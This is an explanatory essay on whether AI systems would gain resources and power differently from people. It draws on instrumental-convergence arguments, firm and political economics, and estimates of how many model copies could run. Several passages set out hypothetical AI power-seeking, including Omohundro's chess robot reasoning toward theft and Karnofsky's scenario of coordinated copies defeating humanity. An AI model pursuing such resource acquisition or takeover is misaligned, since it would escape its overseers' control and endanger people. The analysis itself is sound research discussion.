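# Whether AI systems acquire resources and power differently from people

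## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and one of its topics is how such systems might acquire resources. Much of the literature holds that an AI system able to make and carry out plans would have reason to acquire money, hardware and influence, as people and companies do. A further claim is that acquiring resources would work differently for an AI system. A person who grows rich still has one brain and the same number of hours in a day, whereas a program that gains computers can run more copies of itself, run them faster and perhaps become more capable.

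Suppose a person and an AI system each receive 100 million dollars. The person can stop working for wages, buy advice and hire staff. At 200,000 dollars a year each, she can employ 500 people for one year. She has to find them, explain what she wants, check that they do it and keep them from leaving for a rival. She still thinks at the same speed as before, for about as many hours a day.

In this example, the AI system can rent hardware from a cloud company. Assume that running one copy around the clock costs 50,000 dollars a year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. The money would then pay for 2,000 copies for a year, each starting with everything the original model learned in training. The system could instead run fewer copies that reason for longer about each problem, or spend the money on training a better model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report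 *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to a quarter or less each year, if recent trends hold. On that trend, the same money would pay for at least 8,000 copies a year later, while the person's payroll would cover no more employees than before.

The example overstates the difference between the person and the AI system in two ways. The person can rent the same computers and the same model, and the AI system needs someone willing to take its money, which in practice means a bank, a cloud company and usually a human or a firm to sign the contract. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about how far these two facts weaken it.

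### Terms

A resource is anything that can be used for many purposes, such as money, energy, hardware, access to accounts and buildings, or other people's labour. Spending it on one purpose usually leaves less for the others. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including ones other people oppose. Capability is what a system can do with given resources, regardless of what its operators allow or where they have placed it. A strong model on a machine with no network connection and no budget has high capability but little power. A person with little capability can also have great power, for example by inheriting a fortune.

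Compute means computing work and the hardware that does it. Engineers count it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. One common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or close to 10^20 operations. Developers use training compute to make a model, and anyone who runs the model afterwards uses inference compute. Extra inference compute can run more copies of the model (breadth) or let each copy reason for longer before it answers (depth).

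Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, 1,000 chips can do work that used to take 3,000. Genewein and colleagues apply the term to the whole field and estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for hardware improvement per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound. If the figure is roughly right, an actor that kept the same chips and algorithms would see its share of the world's effective compute fall by about nine-tenths in a year, so it would have to keep acquiring more to hold its position.

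A copy is one running instance of a model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which encode what the model has learned. To run the model, an operator loads that file into the memory of a set of chips. The chips turn incoming text into numbers and combine them with the weights to produce output one piece at a time. Ordinary use doesn't change the file, so other sets of chips can load it and work on other jobs. One set of chips can also run many jobs at once, because each job needs only its own working memory, a record of the task so far.

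That record can also be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital computer can copy a program's memory state as perfectly as its code, and can pause a program for any length of time and then resume it. An operator could let one copy work through a company's accounts for a month, start a hundred duplicates with that month's work in memory, and shut them down when the audit ends. No employer can do this with a human bookkeeper. Copying the file uses almost no resources, but each additional running copy needs more hardware, so compute would be the scarce resource for a self-copying system.

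### Origin of the claim

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, once suggested that a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) developed this kind of speculation into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The first drives he describes are to model their own operation and to improve themselves. In a conference presentation of the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that systems would also seek resources, because more space, time, free energy and matter allow a system to achieve almost any goal more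 fully.

Omohundro's recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms and would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. He concluded in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks, because nothing in its goal counts against theft.

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these goals includes resource acquisition, self-preservation, cognitive enhancement and better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing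 a tax return, for example, is a convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) later recast the argument around power, proposing that agents with suitable planning ability and strategic awareness will by default have instrumental reasons to gain and keep it. Critics of the thesis include Gallow, whose *Instrumental Divergence* tests it using decision theory, and there is formal work on both sides.

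Almost all of the core of this argument applies to any agent with goals, including people, and Bostrom uses human cases to qualify it. If the thesis is true, it explains why an AI system might want money for the same reason a charity or a general does. It doesn't establish whether the AI system could achieve more with the money than the charity could.

The literature often conflates whether an AI system would seek resources with what resources would do for it. An argument that a system has an instrumental reason to seek resources must assume that they would help it, but resources can also help a system that doesn't seek them. An owner could give 100 million dollars' worth of hardware to a system with no tendency to acquire anything, and 2,000 copies of it could then work for that owner. A system might also pursue resources that turn out to be of little use to it. A model's behaviour in a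 test may be evidence about its motives, but it is therefore weak evidence of how much the model would gain from resources. Similarly, little can be inferred about a model's motives from a measured gain from added compute.

### What a qualitative difference could mean

The statement that acquisition by AI systems "differs qualitatively" from acquisition by people has at least three readings:

- (a) Self-change: resources change the acquirer itself, and not only its tools.
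- (b) Returns: the benefit of further resources does not flatten where a person's does.
- (c) Independence: the acquirer no longer needs other people's cooperation.

The self-change reading rests on a physical difference between brains and computers. The human brain, in Carlsmith's summary, has about 10^11 neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second, runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside the skull. Money can buy a person schooling, medicine and better instruments, but it barely changes those numbers, whereas a computer can be expanded to fill a warehouse. Omohundro stated an early form of this reading when he wrote that systems will improve themselves as they acquire more resources, becoming more and more rational. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, saying that people also gain from faster computers, which let them collect and process more data, but that AI systems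 gain disproportionately. The reading would fail if additional compute let AI systems do only more work of the same quality.

Copying also makes it unclear who the acquirer is. The 2,000 copies in the opening example could count as one enlarged actor or as one actor with 2,000 employees. Bostrom suggests that when software can duplicate itself, swap memories and rewrite its own design, final goals may be a better way to tell agents apart than bodies or memories. By that standard, copies that share a goal are a single actor, and buying hardware has changed that actor. If their goals diverge, they look more like employees. Omohundro expects systems to replicate, but he thinks each copy would usually still protect itself because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

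The returns reading concerns how much the next dollar or chip adds. Suppose, for illustration, that an actor with resources R achieves R^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Doubling the resources then multiplies the achievement by 2^α, which is 1.23 if α is 0.3 and 1.74 if α is 0.8. The claim is that an AI system's multiplier stays near the higher figure at a scale where a person's has fallen to something like the lower one.

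Bostrom's discussion of resources supports this less strongly than readers sometimes think. He observes that people gather resources for basic needs, then for comfort, and to a great extent for status. He argues that a superintelligence with no social world would still have reasons to keep acquiring, because it could use more computing to run faster and for longer, and more matter for backups and defences. His case for acquisition without limit, however, depends on self-reproducing space probes. Once these let an agent expand with almost no further effort or resources, he argues, the process could continue "even if it were subject to steeply declining returns". This is a claim about when an agent would stop, and an agent could keep acquiring for a very long time while gaining almost nothing from each addition. Bostrom also says that agents without such an easy way to expand, or with rivals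 of similar strength, may not find further acquisition worthwhile.

Independence concerns whether an agent has to act through other people. Anyone who does faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to act in your interest. A person with 500 employees faces it with each of them. Carlsmith grants that the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology, and that organisations far outdo individuals on some work, especially work that can be split up and done in parallel. Yet these groups are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a corporation with no humans in it would not be. An employee can refuse an order or go to the police, while a copy of an AI system that has the same goal as the original presumably has less reason to do either.

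The chess robot in the founding argument and the AI system in the opening example still depend on others. The robot hires tutors, and the AI system rents its computers from a company that can switch them off. AI systems will probably stop needing people for some things before others. Copies of a system could replace hired analysts and programmers well before anything replaced the landlord, the power company, the bank or the technician who changes a failed part.

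Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others, because a system can fit one without fitting the rest. A model with fixed abilities could do without human staff by running thousands of copies of itself, which would give it some independence with no self-change except in the number of copies. A system that grew more capable with each new rack of chips, all of them on one company's premises, would show self-change without independence.

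### Differences of degree

The differences between AI systems and people may well all be matters of degree, since people also delegate, learn, reinvest and use computers. But differences of degree can compound into large gaps. If two actors start with 100 million dollars each, and one grows its holdings by 10 per cent a year and the other by 40 per cent, then after ten years the first has about 260 million dollars and the second about 2.9 billion.

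Thresholds have a similar effect. If a bank's compliance team can read 1,000 payments a day, it can check every payment from a client who makes 900. If the client makes 10,000, nine in ten go unread, although each is an ordinary payment. Many of the checks that societies place on wealthy or powerful people depend on similar quantities, such as how fast a person can act, how many helpers she needs and how long it takes to recruit them. An actor that works fast enough, needs few enough helpers or recruits them quickly enough escapes the check without doing anything new in kind.

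A difference of kind can also have little effect on power. An AI worker can be copied exactly, memories included, and a human worker cannot. But if the thousandth copy adds nothing to what the first hundred did, copying gives the owner no more power than a modest human workforce would.

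## How people turn resources into power, and what limits them

Most of what a rich or powerful person achieves is other people's work. Money buys labour, tools and allies, and office gives its holder the right to command staff, officials or soldiers. Tools are fairly easy to buy. A factory owner can order a second lathe, though someone still has to run it. People are harder to acquire, because the owner has to choose them, direct them and keep them loyal. The time, effort and money this takes are the human baseline for judging the advantages of a program that can be copied.

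### Choosing people

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that rich buyers can easily get machines and data centres but struggle to hire people who can compete with the best. One reason is that talent is hard to judge for anyone who lacks it in the same field, so a rich outsider often picks the wrong people. Talent is also rare, and buyers who can't judge it themselves must rely on credentials, which leaves them even fewer people to choose from. Many of the best people are also attached to a discipline or a mission, and money alone doesn't win them over.

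Laine's main example is the rocket industry. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, when he had about 4.7 billion dollars. SpaceX started two years later and had much less funding for most of its history. By Laine's figures, Blue Origin now employs 11,000 people and SpaceX 13,000, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Laine finds it hard to see how Bezos could have used his money to prevent this. Laine also cites the Wright brothers, who had the resources of a bicycle shop and beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight.

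Laine chose both cases knowing who had won, and neither shows how much talent mattered compared with strategy, working culture or luck with early customers. SpaceX also needed large sums of money to make progress. The cases are evidence that a company with more money can still fail to secure the best workers, but not of how often this happens. Money has largely succeeded in one field Laine mentions, quantitative finance, where firms have hired away a great many of Britain's top science and mathematics graduates.

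Laine then claims that AI able to replace human labour would remove all three obstacles. Companies now bid against each other for a single star researcher, but anyone who could pay for the hardware could run a copy of a star AI system. He concedes that AI systems may still be hard to judge, but buyers would no longer have to sort through thousands of unique candidates, because every copy of a proven system has the same ability. An AI mathematician would also work on dull problems as readily as on beautiful ones, within the limits of its safety training.

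Copying a model would clearly remove the rarity, provided that its owner will sell access to it. Copying would help less with judgement, because a buyer who can't tell good rocket engineering from bad will also have trouble judging the copies' designs. The last obstacle disappears only if the system has no aims that conflict with the buyer's, and the instrumental convergence thesis gives some reason to doubt that. Laine's argument is also about what money can buy, so the gain he describes would go first to whoever already has capital, whether or not any AI system acquires resources for itself.

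### Directing them

A manager can direct only so many people well, and economists call this limit her span of control. Lucas (1978) based a theory of firm size on this limit in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*. In his model, the people with more managerial talent become managers and the others work for them. Each firm consists of one manager and the labour and capital she controls. Her talent makes everyone below her more productive, but her attention doesn't grow with the firm, so output grows more slowly than staff.

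Suppose that a manager's output is A × n^0.8, where n is the number of employees and A is the manager's talent. The exponent is illustrative. With A set to 1, ten employees produce 6.3 units and twenty produce 11.0. Each doubling of staff multiplies output by about 1.74, so output per employee falls by 13 per cent, and doubling output takes about 2.4 times the staff. If the woman with 100 million dollars directed all 500 of her employees herself, she would get about 144 units. Fifty equally talented managers, with ten employees each, would get about 315 units from the same 500 people.

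The same formula gives the size of firm a manager would choose. She hires until the next employee would add no more revenue than his wage. If p is the price of a unit and w the wage, that happens at n = (0.8 × A × p / w)^5. A manager with 10 per cent more talent therefore hires 1.1^5, or about 1.6, times as many people, and her own income after paying them rises by the same factor. The economist Luis Garicano, summarising Lucas's paper, notes that earnings in the model grow more than proportionally with talent. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, found a similar effect in firms with several levels of management, where ability at the top affects the work of every level below. Differences between people can therefore be very large even though each manager faces diminishing returns.

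Lucas used this kind of formula because economists had observed that a firm's growth rate doesn't depend on its size, a pattern called Gibrat's law. As Garicano explains, the model fits the law only if output depends on staff through a power function, like the one above. A rise in wages then shrinks all firms by the same percentage. However, the law doesn't determine the exponent, and predicting firm sizes with the model also requires an assumption about how managerial talent varies across the population. Since nobody can observe that talent directly, a good fit to firm sizes is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism.

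A manager can extend her reach by appointing other managers. Employees deal with ordinary problems and send only the difficult ones upwards, which saves the attention of the people at the top. But each layer distorts what passes through it. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967 as a loss of control at every added layer. If 90 per cent of what a manager intends survives each layer, for instance, only 59 per cent survives five.

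*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing tasks to AI agents, notes that the limit also depends on the goal and the field, and that critical tasks may need closer and more expensive oversight. Some firms are now giving each manager more people to direct. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, reported by Fortune (2026), 75 per cent of human-resources leaders believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. The survey recorded opinions rather than lost output, but the result fits the idea that managers' attention is limited.

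### Employees' own aims

The principal-agent problem arises even when an employee understands exactly what the employer wants, because the employer usually sees results but not effort, and no contract can cover every situation. The employer can check the work, tie pay to results or threaten dismissal, but all of these have drawbacks. Checking each of 500 employees for one hour a month would take 500 hours, about three times what one full-time person works in a month. The employer would have to hire supervisors, who have their own aims and need checking too.

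Tying pay to results works less well as a group grows, because it becomes hard to tell who produced what. If a firm of five people shares the value of extra work equally, someone who does an extra 100 dollars' worth of work receives 20 dollars. In a firm of 500, she receives 20 cents and would do better to let others make the effort. An employer who can measure individual output can avoid this by paying for it, but workers then neglect whatever the employer doesn't measure.

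The principal-agent problem can also arise with AI systems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the gaps in an employment contract with the gaps in the objective that a developer sets for an AI system. The developer can't specify everything she wants, and because the trained system's goals are opaque, she can't be sure what it is optimising for.

### Keeping supporters

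Rulers depend on people who carry out their orders and can also remove them. *The Logic of Political Survival*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, makes this dependence the centre of selectorate theory. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of those people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is large. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a small group of powerful people.

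The size of a leader's coalition affects what she buys with public money. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a simple example. A leader has 1,000 dollars, which she could spend on a public good worth 20 dollars to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them 100 dollars each, and they prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only 10 dollars each, and they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. A leader with a large coalition therefore has to provide things that also benefit people outside it.

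Supporters' loyalty depends on the ratio of coalition size (W) to selectorate size (S). A rival can promise to spend everything he has on those who help him into office, but once there he will rebuild his coalition from the people he trusts most. A defector's chance of a lasting place in it is W/S, or one in a hundred with a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000. The sitting leader can therefore hold her supporters with less than the rival offers and keep the difference for her own purposes. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, find that leaders provide fewer total benefits the longer they have been in power, and that a growing share of those benefits goes to supporters privately.

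The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than it appeared in the book. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, examined the book's method for separating the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, which is closely correlated with it. The method attributed everything the two had in common to coalition size, so the estimated effect of coalition size was the same as if democracy had been left out. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 coefficients they re-estimated either lost statistical significance or became significant with the opposite sign. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, have since built a different measure and tested it against eight standard indicators of regime type. The dispute is about how well coalition size explains policy, and Clarke and Stone's criticism does not affect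 the simpler claim that a ruler needs people who could desert her.

How much a ruler must satisfy the wider population also depends on her income. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that leaders who fear a revolution may suppress freedoms or provide more public goods, depending partly on where the government's revenue comes from. Laine argues that a state has to listen to strikers and discontented soldiers because it needs their work, and that it would lose this reason to listen if AI systems did the work instead. This is one source of the fear that AI could help a small group seize power.

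### Lifespan and succession

A person's power also ends when she dies, and often earlier. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, argue that supporters desert a leader once they expect her to die, because she can't reward them after her death. Let h be the probability that she lives to the next period. A supporter who stays keeps his place if she lives. If she dies, his chance of a place under her successor is W/S, the same as if he had joined a rival. Staying improves his chance of a place by h × (1 − W/S). If W/S is 0.01, the improvement is 0.97 when h is 0.98, and about 0.50 when h is 0.5.

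To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith coded the causes of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, and separated chronic illnesses, which people close to a leader would probably notice, from sudden ones. They find that in countries with small coalitions, the expectation that a leader will die soon greatly raises her chance of being overthrown. Economic growth improved under sick leaders, as one would expect if they were spending more to keep support. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that sick leaders lose office because they govern badly. The study's weak point is that it infers what supporters knew from later obituaries, although rulers do their best to hide serious illness.

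Even a ruler who commands a whole state and depends on only a small coalition can't expect to hold power for long. Such rulers last about 5.2 years in office on average, compared with 3.1 for leaders with large coalitions. About 46 per cent of those with the smallest coalitions lost power irregularly, for example in a coup or revolution, compared with less than 1 per cent of those with the largest.

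### Companies and states

Organisations have already escaped several of these limits. A company can outlive its founder, and some states have lasted for centuries while every official was replaceable. Organisations can also solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, such as how to build an airliner.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a small model in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, to show how a group can be more capable than its members. A coder in the model scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives heavy weight to the weaker skill. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is also 5. Two firms of six coders produce about 60 units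 in total, whereas two mixed firms of six produce about 165. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

The model also includes coordinators, who are bad at both coding and writing but help others work together. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a firm, because she makes everyone around her more productive. She would rank last if workers were tested individually. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't measurements, but the example suggests that estimating an organisation's abilities from those of its members can be misleading.

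| Limit | One person | A company or state |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and attention | Nearly fixed | Grow with staff, less what meetings and handoffs use up |
| Range of skills | Narrow | Wide, if members complement one another |
| Lifespan | A few decades of work | Open-ended, if succession works |
| Conflicting private aims | Arise when she hires others | Present throughout, and costlier with size |
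| Need for cooperation | Employees, suppliers and supporters | Its own members, as well as outsiders |

The first three limits constrain a person much more than an organisation, while the last two also apply to any organisation she builds. A large company is therefore a better comparison than an individual for an AI system that can run thousands of copies. The self-change reading of the claim is somewhat weaker when the comparison is with a company, since a company also gains new abilities by hiring. The company's remaining disadvantages are the time it takes to recruit, the losses when people work together and the chance that its members will refuse.

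Imas and colleagues put the second of these into a formula. Output per worker in a firm of m workers is the product of the firm's competence, a gain from dividing up the work that levels off as the firm grows, and (1 + m)^(c − 1), where c measures how well the workers coordinate. When c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, and output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. For the coders and writers, c is 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. At 0.9 it would be between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 about 57. When c is above 1, there is no best size, because each added worker raises output per worker. Greater competence raises output by the same proportion at every size, so it doesn't change the best size.

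They call this form "a little 'ad hoc'", and the sizes apply only to the example. The form is useful for distinguishing two kinds of progress in AI. A more competent system could beat a human firm of the same size but still reach the same limit on growth. A system with c above 1 could keep gaining from added copies until it ran out of customers or hardware.

According to Imas and colleagues, three limits keep human firms below that threshold: finite attention and memory, knowledge that people can't fully put into words, and employees' private ambitions. AI copies might avoid all three, because they share the same weights, can pass on their complete working state and can pursue a common objective. Whether any system will cross the threshold is, they say, an empirical question, and they report that today's teams of AI agents coordinate badly.

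Copies of one AI model have largely the same strengths and weaknesses, so a thousand copies of a system that writes badly will still write badly. In the theoretical model, a firm whose people have complementary strengths can outperform an AI system that is more capable than the average person. An owner could run several different AI models together, but would lose some of the shared weights and common representations that were supposed to make coordination easy.

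Employees who refuse orders or report crimes sometimes protect outsiders and even owners. If a thousand copies of an AI system share an objective that their developer specified badly, they may cooperate perfectly with one another and still act against her. The owner's aims would then conflict with those of her entire workforce, whereas in a human firm the conflict is among employees.

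## What copies, speed and coordination add

The owner of a trained AI model can run more copies of it and skip most of the recruiting and teaching that a growing company has to do. But the evidence so far is mixed on whether the copies would work together better than people do.

### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence and argue that all of them grow with compute. One is faster input and output. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and a system with suitable sensors and machinery could act on the world very quickly. Another is faster internal processing, since more compute can let a system finish each step sooner or do many steps at once. AI systems can also have far larger working memories than people and memorise far more. Existing models have memorised large parts of the internet.

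The fourth advantage is substrate independence, which means that a system can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running. Its owner can transfer it to faster hardware or spread its parts over several kinds of machine. The fifth is lossless replication, the exact copying of a system's program and memory, which also makes backups possible. A firm that loses an experienced engineer loses much of what she knew, but the owner of an AI system can restore a lost copy from its last backup.

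The sixth is the sharing of experience. People pass on what they learn by talking, writing and demonstrating, and much of it gets lost. An AI developer can record everything that one copy saw and did, then train other copies on the record. Copies with identical weights can also share what they learn more directly. Training computes a small correction to the weights from each example, so a thousand copies could each work through different examples, average their corrections and apply the result. Every copy would then have learned from all the examples.

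Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. A copy's record shows what it did and what happened next, but perhaps not the information that led it to act. Sharing lessons between copies also takes effort from the operator. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so what a copy learns at work stays in its own working memory until it writes the lesson down for the others or someone trains the model again.

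The claim that all six advantages grow with compute is slightly too strong. A model copies as exactly onto one machine as onto ten thousand, so more hardware makes exact copying more useful but not more exact. Most of the support for the self-change reading comes from speed and memory, the advantages that change what a single system can do. Replication and shared experience matter more for independence, because they replace recruits and teachers.

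Digital systems have disadvantages too. Brains compute with analogue signals, which could in principle use less energy than digital computation, and a digital system must convert signals whenever it interacts with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication has benefited people. Because people can say and hear so little, they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other, whereas a machine that can take in everything may never need to. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

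### How many copies

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run a great many copies. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, estimates that the compute used to train the first AI system able to do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each. Using figures from "biological anchors", a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the post assumes that training the system would take 10^30 operations and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years.

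Karnofsky compared that many copies to over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He argued that they could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, even if none were more capable than a person. They could also increase their numbers by earning money, renting more hardware and finding cheaper ways to run.

The estimate is based on an amount of compute, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took six months, the same chips could run about 630 million copies at a time, provided they run the model as efficiently as they trained it. Both inputs are also rough. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes one-tenth as much compute as in Cotra's central estimate, and that training used about ten times as much compute as her central estimate of what would be available in 2036.

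An estimate that better fits today's language models is based on tokens, the pieces of text these models read and write. Let C be the training compute, f the number of operations needed per token, and t the number of tokens a copy uses to do a year of one person's work. That much compute is enough for C / (f × t) worker-years.

Suppose C is 5 × 10^26 and f is 2 × 10^11, which fits a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and two operations for each weight. Suppose also that a worker's thinking amounts to 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year, or 7.2 × 10^7 tokens. The result is about 35 million worker-years. But an AI system may reread the same files many times, try several approaches and check its results. If it needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same work, the result falls to about 350,000 worker-years.

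| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of one year's work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10^30 | 10^14 FLOP a second, day and night | About 320 million years |
| Token estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^7 tokens | About 35 million worker-years |
| A hundred times the tokens | 5 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^9 tokens | About 350,000 worker-years |
| And ten times the compute per token | 5 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^9 tokens | About 35,000 worker-years |

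The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 9,000. The lowest figure is the size of a large company, with more people than Blue Origin and SpaceX employ together, and the highest is the size of a large country. Most of the uncertainty in the token estimate comes from t, because the number of tokens that equals a year of someone's work depends on the work and on how good the model is at it.

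More hardware and better algorithms would raise all of these figures. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10. That could be enough to run 10 billion copies for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. The researchers also note that more advanced systems might each need much more compute, and that developers might use much of the new hardware for research or simulation instead of running copies.

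Published criticism of Karnofsky's estimate has focused on practical problems. At a 2021 price of about one dollar for 10^17 operations, the training run would have cost 10 trillion dollars, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. A government would therefore probably be involved, and it might use the hardware first for weapons or surveillance. The copies would also be hard to manage. A trading firm manager given a million new staff would need job descriptions and a hierarchy before the staff could do anything useful. Research might be easier to divide up than most office work, and some AI systems could supervise others. Turning research into income would still require prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and sales, which would not go a million times faster with a million more researchers. These objections do little to weaken the conclusion that AI systems could overpower people,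 since that may not require hundreds of millions of copies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expects that the resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says that this number of copies matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take.

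A million copies would do as much thinking as 10 million people if they ran at ten times human speed, or 100 million people at a hundred times. But Amodei gives no calculation, and he builds much of the claim into his definition of powerful AI. He acknowledges that slow software or the physical world may limit the copies.

### Work that has to happen in order

Estimates like these assume that a thousand copies do a thousand times as much work as one. This is correct for unrelated jobs, such as answering letters from different customers. For a single job, the gain depends on how much of the work has to happen in order.

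Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up a job. If a share s of the job is sequential, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before it, and n copies divide the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n). With s at 0.1, ten copies finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one copy, a hundred copies 9.2 times as fast and a thousand copies 9.9 times as fast. Going from a hundred copies to a thousand shortens the job by only about 7 per cent, and no number of copies can make it ten times as fast.

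Speeding up the copies can help even when adding more doesn't. If each of the thousand copies also thinks ten times as fast, the whole job gets about 99 times faster, provided that the tenth of the work that must be done in sequence is thinking. If that tenth is waiting for a chemical reaction, a delivery or a court's decision, the speed-up stays just under ten times.

Amdahl's law would limit a firm with a thousand employees on the same job just as much, so it gives no reason to think that copies are worse than people at dividing up work. But it does mean that easy copying is less useful for some purposes than the population estimates suggest. Owners can partly get around the limit by taking on more work, for example by testing a thousand possible drugs at once, although each test would take as long as before. The formula also overestimates the speedup, because it assumes that the copies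 divide the work perfectly and spend no time communicating.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can measure the overhead of communication between AI agents, which are systems that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using models from three developers. The tasks came from six benchmarks and included web research, financial analysis, software engineering and planning in a game. In some teams, the agents worked independently and the system combined their results at the end. Other teams had a central coordinator, exchanged messages as equals, or mixed the two. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and compute budget.

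Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where the agents could work on separate parts of the problem. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. If a single agent scored 40 per cent on both, a team with a coordinator would score about 72 per cent on financial analysis, and teams would score between 12 and 24 per cent on planning. On web research, agents that exchanged messages as equals did only 9.2 per cent better than a single agent.

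Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the way information is lost between agents. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task, whereas agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which leave things out. Each agent in a team also has a smaller share of the budget for its own work. Mistakes spread too. By one measure, errors multiplied 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. Teams generally stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, because there was less to gain and the overhead of coordination remained.

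These results count against the idea that adding copies automatically improves performance, but the comparison was demanding because each team had to divide a fixed amount of compute. An actor that acquires hardware has more compute in total, so a team that loses to a single agent with the same compute might still win with ten times as much. The agents also communicated through messages, without copying one another's working memory or pooling what they had learned in training, so the experiments left out some of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the data accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing.

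*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined how team size affects the number of tokens AI agents use to develop applications. Its title refers to a book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. As the team grew to about eight agents, tokens used per agent fell. Beyond that, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. Imas and colleagues' formula for human firms also gives a best size when workers coordinate imperfectly, but the two results can't be compared directly because the study measured token use and the formula describes output.

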